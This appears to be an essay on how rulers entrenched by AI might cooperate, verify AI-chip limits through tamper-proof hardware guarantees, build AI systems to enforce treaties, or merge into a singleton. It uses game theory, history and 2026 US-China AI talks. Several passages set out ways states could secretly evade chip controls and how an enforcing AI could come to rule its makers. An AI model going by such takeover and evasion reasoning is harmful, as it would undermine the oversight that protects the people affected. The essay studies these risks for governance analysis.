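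The revolutions of 1848 weakened this arrangement. Metternich fled Vienna, and France elected as president Napoleon's nephew, who soon made himself emperor and wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815. In 1853 Nicholas occupied Ottoman provinces in what is now Romania, expecting Austria's support in return for his help in Hungary. Austria instead told him to withdraw, and in December 1854 it allied with Britain and France, which were fighting Russia in the Crimea. Austria never joined the fighting, but Russia did not forgive it, and stood aside when France and Piedmont took Lombardy from Austria in 1859 and when Prussia drove Austria out of German politics in 1866.

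The monarchs' shared fear of revolution had lasted longer than their agreement about territory, but it was not enough on its own to keep them allied. Nicholas I of Russia had saved Franz Joseph's rule in Hungary in 1849, but Austria did not support him in the Crimean War five years later.

Entrenchment would remove much of the fear that Owen describes, and with it much of the reason to stop a revolution in a neighboring country. Entrenched rulers would also need less help from one another. They would mostly want promises not to sabotage their AI systems, arm their opponents or shelter defectors from their inner circle. They would still share some dangers, including an AI system that escaped its owner's control and any new state or private group that built AI strong enough to threaten them all.

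### Joint management by the superpowers

The spread of nuclear weapons was a shared danger of this kind for the United States and the Soviet Union. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year. It recognises only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and the other members promise never to acquire one. The treaty has made the world safer and has also protected the status of the states that already had the bomb.

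In June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which committed their countries to consult urgently whenever a nuclear war seemed possible, including one that involved other countries. According to Henry Kissinger, Brezhnev had first wanted the two countries to renounce using nuclear weapons only against each other. That would have left each free to use them on anyone else, and the Americans insisted on a looser agreement.

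China saw these agreements as a plan for the superpowers to run the world together. But Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in April 1974 that the superpowers' collusion was partial and temporary, while their rivalry was permanent. There was some evidence for this. Four months after the 1973 agreement, Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel. The superpowers jointly sponsored a ceasefire, but when it broke down, Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops alone, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert without consulting him. The superpowers never promised to keep each other's rulers in office, and each kept encouraging the other's critics.

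### When cooperation pays

Game theory offers a simple test of whether rivals can keep a bargain that no one enforces. Suppose two rulers deal with each other year after year. Each gets *R* a year while both cooperate, *T* in a year when it cheats and the other does not, and *P* when both are hostile. If either cheats, both are hostile from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a ruler values next year compared with this one. Cooperating for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

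δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A ruler with δ at 0.5 gets 6 from either cooperating or cheating. A ruler with δ at 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from cheating.

Permanent rule raises δ, because a ruler who expects to be in power next year has more to lose then. But if cheating goes unnoticed for *n* years, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The table shows how long cheating could stay hidden before it benefited a ruler who values every year in power equally, assuming the same *R* and *P* as before.

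| Yearly risk of losing power | Cheating gains 5 a year | Cheating gains 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 111 years |

Rulers who are almost certain to stay in power could therefore sustain a bargain even with poor inspections, as long as the gains from cheating were modest and the other side could still retaliate afterward. If one side could permanently disarm the other by cheating, it would face no punishment, and no amount of patience would sustain the bargain.

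Shifting power also undermines the bargain. Suppose one ruler's country grows faster and would now get 2.5 a year from mutual hostility instead of 1. Its threshold rises to 0.8. Once it would get 3 from hostility, it has no reason to keep the old terms, and the commitment problem makes it hard for the rulers to agree on new ones.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two hostile rulers who each expect the other to stay hostile have no reason to change, however patient they are. If inspectors raised a false alarm once every fifty years on average, and the punishment were permanent, the bargain would last about fifty years. Permanent rulers would therefore need a way to resume cooperation after an apparent violation.

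### Checking a rival's chips

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but counting computers would not show whether they run a hospital's records or train a cyberweapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could sign a statement, for example that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Opening the case would erase the keys the processor needs to sign such statements, and could destroy the chip. The device could also enforce rules by blocking the training of models above an agreed size.

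A rival would trust such a device only if it were confident that nobody had built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggested that two hostile blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and that the device would lock if the processors disagreed. They also suggested that inspectors examine one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. A cheat who slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage, rising to more than 99% for 5,000.

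The strongest doubts about such a system concern chips and software that escape it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They may fail to find smuggled chips, they may stockpile chips before a ban takes effect, and they may refuse to let rivals into military data centres. If governments did not trust the monitoring, their last resort would be to switch off their chips and let the other side check that the chips had no power, but this would mean giving up the benefits of the AI they already had.

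Algorithms also improve, so a limit on computing power becomes less effective every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years at the lower rate, or about 30 in two years at the higher rate. A state also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because the whole model may fit on one ordinary disk.

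These problems would be smaller for entrenched powers in one respect, because a ruler whose AI systems did the research could stop it by order, whereas Barnett's plan requires tracking human researchers who might move abroad. But if AI systems did the research, inspectors would have no human researchers to interview.

### Bargains about power itself

Aarne and Petrie also considered agreements that would stop AI from changing the distribution of power. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the size of models or the number of chips each may own, share their leading models, or give each bloc the means to switch off much of the other's computing power. States would rarely need to use this veto, but it would give a state that had fallen behind something to bargain with. A sovereignty guarantee, which is weaker, would let the leader keep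 advancing as long as it built nothing that threatened others, such as a missile defence that made their nuclear weapons useless.

Leaders would prefer to give the second guarantee, but Aarne and Petrie explain why followers should want the first. Nobody can list in advance every invention that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and by the time an unexpected one appeared, the follower would be too far behind to insist on a new promise.

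Whether such an agreement lasts depends on what the powers think of winning. Aarne and Petrie's model has two powers, and the first to cheat sets off a race that one of them wins for good. Let *U* be the value of winning compared with keeping the balance, *D* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *W* the chance that the first to cheat wins otherwise. Losing is worth nothing. Neither cheats if

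*U*(1 − *D*)*W* < 1.

They thought 1.5 was a reasonable value for *U* and 10% for *D*, the chance of catastrophe. With these values, the agreement holds if the first power to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning, which quick detection could plausibly ensure. A power that was already well ahead, with an 80% chance of winning, would keep to the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%.

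The result is sensitive to *U*, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If *U* is 2, the limit on *W* falls to 56%. If *U* is 3, the limit is 37%, and no detection system could help, because even a cheat caught immediately would have a 50% chance of winning the race. An entrenched ruler who was content with a secure country would put *U* near 1, while one who thought only about the remaining threat from rivals might put it far above 3.

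### Treaties that AI would enforce

States could go further and build an AI system together to carry out their bargain. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of an AI-run institution that could enforce a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. Before giving the system any power, the parties could test copies of it in simulated emergencies, including ones in which a party tried to bribe or trick it. They might also be able to read its reasoning directly. A human inspector or judge might secretly favour one side for years, but each party could keep examining its own copy of the AI for signs of bias.

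An AI system built to enforce the agreement would avoid the commitment problem, because a state that was about to become stronger could not get the system to change the old terms. The system would also have to reliably have the goals its makers intended, which nobody can yet guarantee. If it were strong enough to stop a great power from cheating, it would be strong enough to rule that power, so creating it comes close to a full political union.

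Someone would also have to be able to correct the system's rules. Aarne and Petrie studied this for rules built into chips. The chips would accept an update only if enough of the participating states had signed it. If every state must sign, any one of them can block a repair, and the chips may stop working when the old version expires. If fewer signatures are required, two states in a group of three could together withhold a renewal and make demands on the third. Harrison Wagner saw the same danger in a world of three powers.

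They also noted that a state might secretly get around the rules on its own chips while its rivals stayed bound by them. They therefore thought an agreement based only on checking compliance would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips, since a state that caught another cheating could respond immediately.

### What governments have agreed so far

As of December 2026, nothing close to these schemes exists. In June the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) called for a new détente built around such an agreement and warned that American advances might tempt China to move against Taiwan first.

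The two governments have since talked more. They agreed at a May summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that negotiators in September discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Donald Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

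Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). But both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November the incident channel was still under development, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two sides also planned to exchange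 methods for testing advanced models.

At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the pledge as a ban on launching any major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. Neither government has announced a way to verify compliance.

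The United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before that meeting, and the two countries have not yet finished a tariff deal. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect both to test the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Agreements among more countries are weaker still. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but neither can bind anyone. China's new organisation in Shanghai has no power to inspect. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

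### From limiting dangerous AI to protecting rulers

None of these agreements protects a ruler, and there are good reasons to want more of them. An incident channel could prevent an accidental war, and a limit on training could give people time to learn how to control very capable AI. An agreement protects rulers if it obliges its members to help one another against their own people, or if it takes away the means for anyone outside government to resist. But the same mechanisms can be used both to improve safety and to protect rulers.

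| Provision | How it limits dangerous AI | How it could protect rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Exposes secret training projects | Shows rulers which citizens have AI of their own |
| Operating licences for chips | Stop a banned project | Switch off an opposition group's computers |
| Ban on sabotage | Prevents escalation between rivals | Removes one of the last outside threats to a ruler |
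| Incident channel | Warns of AI that has escaped control | Lets rulers warn each other of plots |

A safety agreement may do little to address domestic power. The Shenzhen pledge, for example, requires a human to take part in the decision, and one ruler giving orders to an automated army would meet that requirement.

The Quadruple Alliance shows how a pact against a shared danger might become a pact to protect each other's rule. Its members founded it to prevent a return of Napoleonic conquest, which was a real danger. Within five years, three of them had decided that a constitution in Naples was a danger of the same sort. The Troppau Protocol justified intervention on the grounds that a revolution threatened other states, and rulers could say the same about AI in their opponents' hands. They might sometimes be right, since a group that used AI to fight a dictatorship could also use it to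 make a biological weapon. If the rulers alone decided which AI was dangerous, they would probably widen the definition over time.

Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards against abuse. The controls would apply only to specialised AI chips, not personal devices. Small groups of chips could always run anything, and several states would have to consent to any change in the rules. If chips needed a licence to operate, one from any major state could be enough, so that no government could disable someone's computers on its own.

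Requiring consent from several states protects them from one another, but it protects their people only if at least one of the states would refuse to join in repression. Under the licence rule, a dissident group in one country could keep its computers running with a licence from another, as long as some ruler was willing to grant it out of principle or to annoy a rival. In a condominium, each ruler would have promised not to grant such licences.

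An agreement could also protect people directly. Aarne and Petrie remark in passing that whoever controls a largely automated army controls the country, and that hardware guarantees could help keep such an army under democratic, civilian control. States could require one another to adopt these guarantees, so that several branches of government would have to approve any use of force at home. Entrenched rulers would have no reason to propose or accept such a rule, so it would have to go into the agreement while some powers still answered to their people, as Castlereagh's government did in 1820.

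## Could the powers merge into one?

Rulers who protect each other's position still run separate states, and any of them could return to rivalry. Merging would remove that option. Apart from conquest, the powers could merge in three ways. Several might agree to unite, a successful power might take over a failing one, or an authority they had set up for a limited purpose might grow stronger than any of them.

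### The long trend towards fewer states

The number of independent political communities has fallen over thousands of years, which is one reason to expect unification eventually. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and 193 in 2005. He thought the trend pointed towards a world state, though it might take hundreds or even thousands of years.

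Carneiro attributed the trend to war in enclosed places. In Amazonia, a village that lost a war could move to another part of the forest, so villages stayed independent. Desert, mountains and sea enclosed the river valleys on Peru's coast, so the losers had to stay and obey the winners, and chiefdoms and then states formed. Hardly any empty land is left today, so the whole planet resembles those valleys. Settlements in space might again give the losers of a war somewhere to go.

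The evidence here is mostly for unification by force. Carneiro told an interviewer, "Societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty". *Political Integration without Warfare*, a comment on Carneiro's work, agrees that conquest or the threat of it is the usual cause, but adds that independent communities sometimes unite because a neighbouring power threatens to subjugate them.

The dates derived from the trend are also very uncertain. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) measured the effective number of states, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of their shares. If three states hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's land, the effective number is 2.6. The world's effective number fell from close to a million to 24 over 5,000 years, and would reach one around the year 4000 if the decline continued at the same rate. *How the Number of States Has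 Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) put the date around 3700 by area and 5000 by population.

Taagepera also found that the typical large state stayed above half its greatest size for only 130 years, and that this had not changed in five millennia. A world state that resembled these states might therefore break up fairly soon. The number of countries has not fallen steadily either. It dropped from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914 (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, *Globalization and Political Structure*, 2016), but rose from 76 at the end of the Second World War to 191 by 2005 (The Tufts Daily, *Glocal Economics*, 2005).

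### Why Wendt expects a world state

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, gave a reason for the trend and guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years. By a world state he meant a global authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their cultures, local politics and even their own armies, as long as a common authority could make binding decisions about force.

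Wendt's argument relies on two forces. The first is that frightened states compete for better weapons, so war becomes more destructive until no state can protect its people alone. He did not think this was enough, because nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. The second is the desire for recognition, which means that people and groups want others to accept that they have rights. A state that can lawfully kill foreigners in a war does not fully recognise them, so they have a reason to keep struggling until some authority can enforce their rights.

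Wendt described five stages: unrestrained hostility, mutual recognition of sovereignty with limited wars, a commitment to settle disputes peacefully, mutual defence, and finally a world state. He argued that every stage except the last is unstable. Even under mutual defence, a member could leave and rearm. Great powers have the least reason to take the final step, but Wendt expected smaller states to push them towards it by acquiring more destructive weapons or by federating into new great powers.

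Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to Wendt calling a world state "inevitable". Constructivists such as Wendt hold that world politics depends on what people believe and choose, and people could choose against a world state. Wendt had allowed that choices affect the path and the timing, and that a plague or an asteroid could prevent the outcome, but not that people could keep refusing. The criticism seems right because the later stages depend on governments caring more and more about foreigners, which they might not do.

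Entrenchment creates a further problem for Wendt's argument. He argued that a world empire based on force could not last because its subjects would revolt. If the Axis had won the Second World War, he wrote, the conquered peoples would either have broken away or gained recognition. Automated police could prevent such revolts, so a despotic world state might be stable. Entrenched rulers would also feel less pressure from their own people to recognise foreigners. But the arms race would remain, and fear of a disarming strike might make it a stronger motive for union than Wendt supposed.

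In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader concept, the singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a powerful AI system that did little except keep the peace. It could stop arms races, but if it turned out badly, no other state would exist to overtake it, shelter its refugees or offer a better example. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because of the same historical trend.

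His definition also covers the third route to unification. A treaty-enforcing AI system strong enough to rule the powers that built it would be a singleton, even if each ruler kept a flag and an army.

### The cost of governing people who differ

Economists have asked why the world is not already one country. *On the Number and Size of Nations*, by Alesina and Spolaore, treats a country's size as a trade-off. A larger population can share the cost of courts, roads and defence, but more people have to live under laws they dislike.

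Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and each government costs $60 billion a year, or $6,000 per person. If a single government could serve both for $60 billion, a merger would save everyone $3,000 a year. But if the average person would pay $4,000 a year to avoid living under compromise laws, majorities in both countries would probably vote against it. A ruler who kept the savings and ignored the objections would gain $60 billion a year.

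Alesina and Spolaore found that democratisation leads to secessions. Rulers who don't have to listen to their subjects may form states that are too large. Entrenchment would remove the popular resistance that stops many mergers, but not the disagreement between the rulers.

The benefits of size also vary. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022) explains that freer trade makes small countries more viable, while an outside threat makes large ones more attractive. Closed technology blocs would therefore encourage mergers, and so would a common enemy. Two of three great powers might unite against the third, but a union of all three would have no outside enemy to keep it united.

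In principle, a union could compensate the people who dislike its policies. Spolaore noted that such payments are rare, partly because nobody can be sure they will continue. Once a minority has joined, it cannot easily make the majority keep paying.

### What the Americans and Europeans had

The thirteen American states formed a loose confederation during their war of independence. Its Congress could not levy taxes, and changing the confederation's rules required every state's consent. Rhode Island blocked one proposed import tax in 1782, and New York's conditions defeated another in 1786. Britain still held forts on American territory, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade.

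Delegates from twelve states wrote a new constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. They settled the main dispute between large and small states by giving every state two senators and dividing seats in the House of Representatives by population. They also dropped the unanimity rule, so the constitution could take effect once nine states ratified it, and the new government began work in 1789. Rhode Island did not join until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade.

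The American states shared a language, a legal tradition and a recent victory. Their politicians also had less to lose than an entrenched ruler would, because most governors served short terms and could seek office in the new government. New York's governor, George Clinton, had held his post since 1777 and opposed the constitution, but a state convention ratified it by 30 votes to 27. Clinton later became vice-president. No convention could overrule an entrenched ruler, who would also have little reason to accept a temporary office in exchange for permanent power.

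The European Union, which began in 1951 when six countries agreed to put their coal and steel under a common authority, came closest to the third route. Widgrén (1999) described the Union's treaty as an incomplete contract that gives a supranational body the power to propose laws. Somebody has to fill the gaps in such a contract. In 1964 the European Court of Justice filled one by ruling that European law overrides national law, a rule the founding treaties did not contain.

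Governments accepted the ruling partly because their own courts applied it and their voters could remove them if they defied it. They could also leave, as Britain did in 2020 without anyone trying to stop it by force. The members kept their own armies and police, and for most of the period the United States defended them against the Soviet Union. Greece, Spain and Portugal joined only after their dictatorships had fallen. Wendt thought a completed European Union on a global scale would be a world state, but entrenched rivals would have no elected governments or outside protector, and they could not leave a singleton.

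### Unions between autocrats

Autocrats have united, most successfully when each kept his throne. After Britain announced that it would withdraw from the Gulf, six small monarchies formed the United Arab Emirates in December 1971, and a seventh joined two months later. Just before the federation formed, Iran occupied three islands that two of the seven claimed. Each ruling family still governs its own emirate, and major federal decisions need the votes of five of the seven rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Bahrain and Qatar took part in the early talks but chose to become separate states.

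Egypt and Syria tried a fuller merger in 1958. Syria's president stepped down, and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt banned its political parties and gave Egyptians many of the senior posts. In September 1961 Syrian officers seized Damascus and restored independence. Carneiro described the same weakness in early chiefdoms, where a paramount chief who left conquered chiefs in office risked their breaking away. One of the chiefs under Coosa, in what is now Georgia, did so in the sixteenth century. Powhatan, who ruled much of coastal Virginia, replaced conquered chiefs with his own relatives. A ruler considering joining a union as the junior partner would know that the senior partner could likewise either keep them in office or replace them.

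A failing ruler would fear absorption by a rival. East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990, less than a year after the Berlin Wall opened, because its people had voted for parties that wanted unification. Egon Krenz, its last Communist leader, later spent almost four years in prison over killings at the border. An entrenched ruler would not have to hold such a vote, so a rival would have to offer terms the ruler could trust. A failing power with nuclear weapons could demand far more than Scotland received in 1707, when its parliament agreed to union with England partly in return for nearly £400,000. Much of that money went to investors in a failed Scottish colony, including some members of the parliament.

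### What would an entrenched ruler gain?

Consider two equal rulers, each of whom would control half of a merged state. Let *d* be the share of output that each now spends on defence against the other, *w* the chance that war destroys either ruler if they stay apart, and *b* the chance that the partner removes the ruler after a merger. Merging pays if

*b* < 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*).

| Relations between the powers | Defence spending (*d*) | Risk from war (*w*) | Highest acceptable risk of betrayal (*b*) |
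|---|---|---|---|
| Stable peace | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Arms race | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Arms race and likely war | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Rulers would gain most from merging when their rivalry was most dangerous, but they would also trust each other least then. Rulers at peace would have little reason to merge, even if they trusted each other. For a ruler who cared about being supreme as well as safe, even a small loss of status might outweigh the added safety.

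AI systems built to serve a compromise might lower the risk of betrayal. A system like those in *AGI and Lock-in* could command the merged army under terms both rulers had agreed on beforehand. It could also make Spolaore's compensation payments credible, because a ruler who later became dominant could not order the system to stop the payments. The rulers could strike this bargain most easily if they wanted different things, such as one caring mostly about religion at home and the other about resources in space.

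The rulers could hand over their military strength gradually. Suppose each has 50 units and gives the joint system 5 at each of ten stages. If one ruler cheats at the first stage, that ruler has 50 units and the other has 45, but the joint system has 5 and is built to side with the honest ruler, so the two sides are equal. If one cheats at the second stage, the cheater has 45 units against a combined 55. Cheating therefore never gives either ruler an advantage, provided that the system works as both intend.

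That condition is hard to meet, because a hidden flaw in the joint system could give one ruler control of everything. A ruler whose AI was much weaker than the other's might not find the flaw through inspections. If both rulers had to agree to every change in the terms, the union could deadlock, as the American confederation did.

### Would a winning bloc split again?

If a union left some powers out, some of its members could later exclude the others too. Forethought's Tom Davidson illustrates this with 100 parties that each control an equal share of the world economy. If larger trading blocs grow faster, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the bloc would shrink from 26 parties to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2.

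Parties that foresaw this might prefer that nobody be excluded. If every majority formed at random, a party would have a 2% chance of being among the last two. Its average share would still be 1%, the same as at the start, but it would have traded a safe share for a 98% chance of becoming irrelevant.

Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite them, so that no smaller group would have an equally strong reason to exclude the rest. They might use AI to bind themselves never to split. The winner might also be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

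Ideology would probably do less to hold entrenched rulers together. Their main common interest might be staying in power, which would not stop 26 of them from excluding the other 25. Government power could prevent such a split only after the members had become one state. A bloc of entrenched powers that wanted to outgrow the others would therefore have a strong reason to merge fully first, or to build the binding AI system that Davidson mentions. Later splits would be less tempting if growth had slowed by then, since a smaller group could no longer pull far ahead of the rest.

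### Can competition itself be locked in?

Many accounts of lock-in assume a single ruler. *What is lock-in?* describes a definition that requires an AGI singleton whose values do not change. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) wrote that competition between societies could cause change and so prevent lock-in, but he also listed predictable competitive dynamics as one of three kinds of long-run future. In such a future, rival states might be replaced, but rulers would always be under pressure to adopt whatever made their states stronger, and could not safely ignore it.

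Competition is easier to stop when there are few competitors. Suppose a practice gives an advantage to anyone who adopts it, and each power independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 86% with three powers but only 0.6% with a hundred. A few great powers could therefore often agree to limit a harmful practice, whereas hundreds of independent settlements in space probably could not. Very strong defences would also reduce the pressure to compete, because a state that nobody could conquer would lose less by falling behind.

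One objection is that rivalries between states tend not to last. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, then helped to found the European Union. Anyone who expects a competition to last forever has to explain what would stop its members from settling, merging or defeating one another. It is easier to see how a single ruler could prevent change, by watching everyone and controlling the succession.

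The objection is weaker for entrenched powers than the European example suggests. France and Germany made peace after defeat and occupation had given both new governments, with American troops in Europe and a common enemy to the east. Rivals whose rulers never changed and who faced no outside power would have to end their competition by agreement, and the commitment problem might prevent an agreement for a long time. The competition could still end if one ruler gained a decisive lead or a near-disaster frightened them all. It could last for centuries under those conditions, but it would be permanent only if no power could ever win and the rulers could never reach an agreement they all trusted.
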